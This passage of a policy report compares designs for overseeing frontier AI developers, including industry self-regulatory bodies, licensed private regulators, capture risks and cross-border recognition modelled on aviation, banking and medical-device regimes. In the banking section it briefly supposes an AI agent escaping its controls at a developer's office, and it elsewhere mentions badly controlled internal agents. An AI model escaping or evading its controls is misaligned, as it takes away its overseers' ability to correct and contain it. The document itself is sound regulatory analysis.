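- **Rules:** The government supervisor would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the response was inadequate.
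- **Enforcement:** Staff would audit developers and test their models, including those for internal use only. The organisation would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.
- **Funding:** Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum, as a share of spending on compute.

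The rule-making part combines two existing powers. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot impose its own if the proposal is poor, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The contrast between the substation and winter standards supports giving the AI supervisor both powers, because the industry moved quickly only when the government insisted.

The levy could be small. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If companies spent $100 billion a year on compute, a 0.1 percent levy on that spending would pay for 100 such engineers. An ordinary agency could not match those salaries. Congress already lets bank regulators charge fees and set their own pay scales, but even their top salaries are far below $1 million.

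Thomas also argues that this structure would protect AI oversight from party politics. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but that power would not extend to the members of a private board. However, the supervisor would still answer to the president and could veto rules and candidates for the board. The structure would therefore make political pressure slower and more visible, but would not remove it.

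No such body existed in early December 2026. The administration had circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the effort had stalled. The White House has since pursued the Joint Commitment and the SI Force instead. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his standards body running by the end of the year, which now looks very unlikely. A body with binding powers over every developer would need a law, which Congress has not passed.

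### A stronger agency or a market of private regulators

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint relies more on the government. It would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, because the expertise is already there. The blueprint came out the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology. Altman's praise for Hassabis's plan a month later suggests OpenAI could accept either route.

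A regime can also combine a self-regulatory organisation with a government supervisor. Thomas would split CAISI so that its testing staff supervise the self-regulatory organisation, while its standards work stays where it is. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and give CAISI direct power over developers.

Dean Ball proposed a private alternative in 2025. The government would license private bodies to set and enforce safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the government found that a private body had been careless and revoked its licence, the developers under it would lose that protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

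But the reward only attracts developers who expect to be sued. Reckless companies most need oversight, but they have little reason to join if they think victims could never prove their case. The protection could also leave victims without compensation if a certified developer's standards turned out to be too weak.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which every developer must hire a private regulator. The government licenses these regulators, sets the results they must achieve, and withdraws the licence of any that fail. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and better ways to achieve those results.

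Letting companies choose among private regulators could work well for self-driving cars, where the government can compare the regulators by counting injuries per million miles. It is much harder for rare disasters, because a private regulator could be lax for years without a catastrophe while its clients had lower costs. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lax before 2008, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

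Parts of the private approach have made more progress than the plans for a single national body. California has a law on independent assessors, SB 813, and two of the bills in Congress would use independent verifiers. Neither California nor Congress has created the full market that Hadfield and Clark describe.

### Industry capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees at the public's expense. Self-regulation raises this suspicion because the industry pays for the regulator and helps run it. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

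Financial history gives good reasons for this fear. The New York Stock Exchange largely governed itself before 1934, and its president, Richard Whitney, fought against federal regulation. In 1938 Whitney went to prison for embezzlement. People close to the exchange had known of the thefts and kept quiet. From 2004 the five biggest US investment banks let the SEC supervise them under a voluntary programme. Two of them, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that September, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary testing, so the law should set the date when testing becomes compulsory.

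FINRA's history includes a clear case of capture. In the 1990s, academics found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, a report by lawyers who represent investors, recounts that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had known about this for a long time and done nothing. In 1996 the SEC made NASD give people from outside the industry a much larger role.

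That led to today's board, which has 12 seats for public members, ten for industry members and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. FINRA now wants to give up this public majority, which supporters of an AI version often cite as proof that the public can keep control. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. Several important committees could also have industry majorities, though the audit committee would keep its public majority.

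The proposal would give industry members more voting power. On the current board of 23, ten industry members who vote together need two more votes to win. On the smallest board under the proposal, they would hold seven of 13 seats and could win on their own. On the largest, they would hold ten of 20 seats and need one more vote.

FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 ended the conflict of interest behind the scandal, and that the change would bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. Its professional staff decide on enforcement, independent panels hear disputes and the SEC still oversees FINRA itself. These are real protections, and a majority on the board does not let members decide their own cases, but the board does choose the chief executive and approve the rules.

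Bureaucracy Times described the request as still before the SEC on 23 November. Whatever the SEC decides, the public majority is less secure than its admirers assume, because it depends on bylaws and an old settlement that FINRA can ask to change. In 2004 the SEC proposed requiring independent majorities at all such bodies, but it never adopted the rule. A law for AI would therefore need to include the majority requirement in its own text.

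The board's public members can also lose their independence by gradually acquiring conflicts of interest, a risk that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They would divide the work so that less depends on the board. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Companies would also have to promise funding and access to their models together, for several years, including models they use only internally.

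Industry funding may be less of a problem than they suggest. Nuclear operators and banks already pay much of the cost of their government regulators. A company gains influence when it can withhold its payment or choose another regulator, and a compulsory levy prevents both. Guaranteed access is more important because outside testers currently see only what a developer decides to show them.

Having only six leading AI developers makes capture more likely in one way, because they could easily agree on rules that keep newcomers out. FINRA's 3,200 members, by contrast, include small firms whose interests differ from those of the big banks. Some of the six developers also have financial ties, such as Google's investment in Anthropic. Thomas expects rivalry to help, because a rule that is expensive for one developer may be cheap for another, which will want it enforced. This is plausible for rules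 that affect companies differently, but rivalry offers no protection when a weaker rule would save all six money.

Public agencies can fail in the same ways. The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud for years but did not uncover it. FINRA found in its own 2009 review that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud from at least five sources. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing keep its delegated powers despite 13 open investigations. Choosing a public agency does not prevent capture, although legislators can question its head and citizens can request many of its records.

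### Powers that one private body should not hold

The essay for the Cato Institute objects instead that an AI version of FINRA might write tests, inspect companies, judge disputes, certify models and block their release. A private body with all these powers could decide whether a company survives, so courts would demand close government control over it. The resulting approvals and appeals would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

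In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. No court has struck down the whole arrangement, but a law that copied it for AI would invite the same challenge.

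The Cato Institute essay proposes several specialised private bodies. One for cyber risks could answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, for example, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum level of testing for all the bodies. A federal agency would either make any decision to punish a company or block a model, or quickly review the decision before it took effect.

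Keeping penalties with the government is sensible, and Thomas's design mostly does so. Splitting oversight by type of risk suits model tests better than it suits entity-based oversight. Careless hiring or a badly controlled internal agent could lead to a cyberattack, a biological threat or a theft of model weights. Each specialised body might see one part of the company and assume that another was watching the rest.

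Supporters of a single body mainly argue that ordinary regulation is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) accepts that it is odd for a conservative administration to create such a body, but argues that the idea may be right because frontier AI changes faster than federal rules can. The same newspaper had published a call to abolish such bodies a year earlier. The argument from speed is stronger for tests, which engineers could revise every few weeks, than for binding rules, since the SEC can take 240 days to decide on a rule that FINRA proposes. A law could let the body update its test methods immediately and require government approval only for new duties and pass marks.

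National security complicates every design in which a private body runs the regime. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tests of frontier models would soon produce state secrets, which FINRA examinations never have. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding before the first test which results the public may see, which go only to the developer and which the government must classify.

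### When each arrangement is strongest

A public agency is the best choice for decisions that can stop a company from operating, and for tests that depend on secret information. It needs enough experts to question the developers, which is more realistic if it oversees six companies than if it oversees 60. If Congress will not pay for those experts, the agency could end up approving whatever the companies send it.

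A self-regulatory organisation makes most sense if technical methods change quickly and most of the people who understand them work in the industry. The case for one is stronger if one developer's accident would cost the others money, as it does for nuclear operators. NERC's record suggests that such an organisation also needs a supervisor that sets deadlines and can write the rule itself. Membership should be compulsory, and the law should guarantee the public majority.

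Licensed private regulators are most promising where there are many companies and the government can measure the results within a year or two. They might suit businesses that build products on frontier models, such as customer-service chatbots, where mistakes are common enough to count and can usually be corrected. If private regulators oversaw the developers of the frontier models themselves, the government might not be able to tell a bad regulator from a good one until something terrible happened.

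## Recognising oversight across borders

A frontier developer's models will be sold abroad, including in countries whose officials have never inspected the developer. If every country examined every developer, a company could go through much the same audit dozens of times, but dangerous practices could go unnoticed if each country assumed that another had done the work. Regulators in aviation, banking and medical devices have found ways to rely on one another.

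### Aviation

Each country licenses and supervises its own airlines. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries must recognise the certificates that other countries issue for aircraft and crew. This duty applies only if the issuing country's requirements at least match the international minimum, according to the treaty text quoted in South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*.

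Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how governments oversee aviation safety. It does not audit airlines. Its auditors use a standard list of questions on topics such as aviation law, inspectors' training and accident investigation. A country's score is the share of applicable questions it satisfies. The list had 790 questions in 2024, but some might not apply to a country that builds no aircraft. If 700 applied and the country satisfied 490, it would score 70 percent.

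By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, and the average score was about 69 percent, up from 62 percent ten years earlier. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* also shows that governments averaged 78 percent for having the necessary laws but only 57 percent for getting known safety problems fixed. A country judging another's oversight of AI would likewise learn little from reading its laws.

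When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, 50 results had risen by an average of 21 points and 39 had fallen by an average of 15. ICAO emphasises the overall improvement, but the declines show why recognition needs regular checks.

If a government lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". It publishes the warning and gives all its members the technical details. ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the consequences depend on other governments.

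The United States itself assesses countries whose airlines want to fly there. A US team usually spends about a week with the foreign regulator, and a failure in any one of eight areas puts the country in Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing US services but cannot add any, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

Thailand has been assessed under both systems. ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its website in June 2015, according to *Thailand red flag lifted*, a notice from the Thai aviation authority (CAAT). Later that year the United States moved Thailand to Category 2, citing a shortage of technical officers and problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. Thailand hoped to regain its top US rating by 2018, but the United States did not restore it until April 2025 (Shepardson,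 2025, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*). The EU considered Thailand's case in 2015 and banned none of its airlines, so authorities can act differently on similar evidence.

The EU can ban a single airline or every airline from a country with a weak regulator. Of the 154 airlines on its list in June 2026, 126 were there because of poor oversight in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). In the same update, the EU took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list, after what the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes as 20 years of progress in the country's oversight.

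When a ban covers all of a country's airlines, the well-run ones lose business because of their government's failings, but they also have a strong reason to press for a better regulator. An AI developer that could lose foreign customers in the same way might stop lobbying for weak supervision at home.

### Banking

The Basel Committee agrees minimum rules for banks on matters such as capital. These rules have no legal force in a member's jurisdiction until that member writes them into its own law. Experts from other members then compare that law with the agreed rules and give it one of four grades. The assessments cover 28 jurisdictions with 90 percent of the world's banking assets, and the Committee publishes every result, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*.

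In 2014 assessors examined 13 parts of the US rules and found seven compliant, four largely compliant and two "materially non-compliant". The US was rated largely compliant overall, the second highest of four grades, according to American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime*. The EU was rated materially non-compliant overall that year, the third grade. No bank lost its foreign business as a result. In October 2025 the Basel Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant" for greater clarity, according to its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022).

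Members of the Basel Committee can be slow to adopt its rules because the only penalty for delay is embarrassment. The last part of the package agreed after the 2008 crisis was due in January 2023, but the committee now expects most members to apply it by April 2027.

US banks also object to the method. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, complained that the United States could get a poor grade for technical differences while requiring more capital than other members. The association wants assessors to look at how strong the banks are, which would be fairer to a country with stricter but unusual rules. However, written rules are easier to compare than banking systems, and there is no agreed measure of strength for AI.

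The assessments cover a country's rules, so supervisors use supervisory colleges to deal with particular banks. A college is a standing group of officials from the countries where a bank operates. The home supervisor leads the college and oversees the whole banking group, while the other supervisors oversee the bank's business in their own countries. They exchange findings, plan joint inspections and prepare for a crisis. Within the EU, members must also try to reach joint decisions on how much capital the group needs.

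An early college of supervisors failed badly with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had its holding company in Luxembourg, its head office in London and branches in about 70 countries. Several supervisors formed the college in the late 1980s, but none of them was responsible for the whole group, and BCCI hid huge losses by moving money between countries. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991. In 1992 the Basel Committee agreed that every international bank should have one capable home authority supervising the whole group, and that other countries could restrict or refuse a bank without such a supervisor. US law had already made proper home supervision a general condition for foreign banks to open a branch.

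A supervisory college could suit a frontier developer. US officials might lead it, with members from the EU, the UK, Japan and other large markets. If an AI agent escaped its controls at the developer's London office, British officials could tell the others the same day. But the college would need a home supervisor with legal access to the whole company, and no US agency has that access yet.

### One audit for five medical device regulators

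Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share the work of inspecting device makers through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A private auditing firm checks each manufacturer against ISO 13485, the management-system standard that US law now requires, and against the extra rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. The firm does a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between.

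Auditors grade faults from 1 to 5 by a common formula. If a company that makes infusion pumps failed to investigate complaints properly, the fault would start at grade 3, because it directly affects product safety. A repeat would start at 4, and it would reach 5 if the company had also shipped defective pumps. The auditing firm must report any grade 5 to the regulators within five working days. Officials in Brazil and Japan can therefore read the same report and know how serious the fault is.

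The regulators also check the auditing firms. They assess a firm's offices, watch its auditors at work and can withdraw its recognition. This safeguard is important because the manufacturer chooses and pays the firm, as Poly Implant Prothèse did.

Each country decides how to use the report. Canada has required it since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still visit if it suspects a problem. Every regulator still decides for itself whether a product may go on sale.

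This program is the easiest of the three to copy for AI, because countries would not have to agree on which models are safe. One audit could examine a developer's security, reporting channels and control of internal agents. A short extra section could cover each country's own rules, such as its deadline for reporting incidents.

### What recognition depends on

All three sectors have a shared standard, a check on whoever applies it and a way to withdraw trust, whereas AI has only parts of these.

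| | Aviation | Banking | Medical devices | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | ICAO's safety standards | Basel rules | ISO 13485 | ISO/IEC 42001 for management; no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Check on the checker | Audits of governments by ICAO | Assessments by other members | Regulators assess the auditing firms | None |
| Withdrawing trust | Freeze or ban the country's airlines | Refuse or restrict the bank | Drop the auditing firm, or inspect directly | Each country acts under its own law, if it has one |

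Iceland's banking collapse in 2008 showed the risk of requiring one country to accept another's supervision. European rules let the Icelandic bank Landsbanki take deposits in Britain through a branch that Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising. British regulators had little power to stop the branch from taking deposits. When the bank failed that October, about 300,000 British savers lost access to their money, and the British government repaid them.

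### Three proposals for AI

Google wants governments to sign reciprocity agreements with the United States. If Google's proposed industry-funded regulator verified a model, the other countries in the agreement would automatically treat it as verified. Thomas sees this as the lasting solution, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals.

Reciprocity would save developers from repeating slow and expensive tests, and few countries have the experts to run them well. But Google proposes that countries automatically accept the approval itself, which goes further than the device program. Google also doesn't say who would check the US regulator or how a country could stop accepting its decisions. Because most of the leading developers are American, other countries would mostly accept US approvals and offer few of their own. They would have more reason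 to agree if they could send observers to the tests and suspend recognition after a serious failure.

An international body could do the checking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set standards, monitor whether developers and data centres follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Monitoring would begin with published documents, then add remote checks that show whether chips are in use without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres.

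Belfield contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify countries, as ICAO does. Certifying countries requires fewer inspectors and intrudes less on companies. Inspecting developers directly gives better evidence when a government is protecting a national champion, but governments will resist it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took more than a decade to produce its model agreement for full inspections. In the 1990s, US drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

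To persuade countries to join, Belfield would allow exports of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. Only a few countries, all US allies, control the most important steps in chipmaking. The threat is strongest against countries that import many chips but have weak AI rules, but the restrictions would encourage smuggling and resentment. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could reach the frontier with less computing power, as Caputo expects some to do.

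Government AI testing institutes already cooperate across borders. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to build a common approach to testing and to consider exchanging staff, and that December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. An international network of institutes first met in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested the same Meta model and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. This work helps prepare for recognition, because a country needs to know what could have changed a foreign score before it can rely on it. But the institutes do not approve models for one another, and most have no power to compel a developer to cooperate.

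### Secret tests and rival states

Some tests, such as the US government's classified cyberattack benchmarks, have to stay secret. A British regulator might therefore learn that a model had passed but not what it had done in the test.

As a partial solution, both countries could run their own secret tests on the same older models and compare the rankings. If the rankings agreed, each country would have some reason to trust the other's results without seeing the questions. This would work less well for a new model with abilities that the older ones lacked.

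Access can also end suddenly. As worded, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models would have covered a foreign government's testers too. A reciprocity agreement should provide for such cases, perhaps by letting each partner keep a small group of cleared testers.

Recognising oversight across borders is harder between rival states. Aviation includes them because nearly every country wants its aircraft to land abroad, and no government gains from a foreign airliner crashing on its territory. Even so, 22 Russian airlines were on the EU's banned list in June 2026. In banking, Russia's entry in the Basel Committee's progress reports has not changed since September 2021.

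A rival may see an AI inspection as spying and a safety test as a way to learn its military capabilities. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on US rules or test a model's hacking capabilities. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Threatening to withhold chips would put little pressure on a country that export controls already cut off, although offering to relax the controls in return for inspections might have some influence. Without China, the agency could not assure its members that Chinese developers were following the same rules.

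### Foreign and open-weight models

A country can still set conditions for foreign models sold on its territory. For closed-weight models, which stay on computers the developer controls or authorises, Thomas would put the duty on the companies that provide access. Cloud hosts, resellers and businesses that build products on a foreign model could not offer it in the United States until the US regulator had certified the version used there. The foreign developer would have to follow rules it had no vote on, as foreign companies on US stock exchanges already do.

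Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them. The developer may be abroad, earn nothing from a particular user and have no reason to apply for approval. Thomas would again regulate the businesses that use them:

- **Registry:** The government would test open-weight models at public expense and list those that met US requirements. Businesses could use only listed models.
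- **Failed models:** Someone could propose a fix, such as an added filter, and pay for another test.
- **Modified models:** A business would have to declare, with penalties for lying, that it had not retrained the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

Thousands of businesses could rely on one public test of a model, and a cloud host could easily check that a customer's copy matched the tested one. But many businesses retrain open models, so their copies would no longer match. A hospital that had retrained a model on medical records might mistakenly declare that the model's safeguards were intact. The regulator could ask for a short test after substantial retraining, though this would add costs for small users.

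Thomas concedes that blocking will not stop a determined individual, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. This argument is reasonable for accidents and careless products, but less so for a criminal who runs a model on private computers to plan a cyberattack, since that person would ignore the registry.

Under the registry, US officials would also test the model but not supervise its developer. They could measure whether the published weights help with biological weapons, but they would not know whether the developer was using stronger models internally or securing them adequately. Only a regulator in the developer's home country could inspect that, and there might not be one, or it might refuse to share what it found.

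Withdrawing trust also has less effect on open-weight models than on airlines. A country can turn away an airline the day it loses confidence in the airline's regulator. If the country removed an open-weight model from the registry, cloud hosts and law-abiding businesses would stop using the model, but every copy already downloaded would still work. Recognising a foreign regulator's approval is therefore riskier for open-weight models, and a country might reasonably insist on seeing the test results before the developer publishes the weights. It could enforce this only if the developer wanted something from the country, such as customers or chips.
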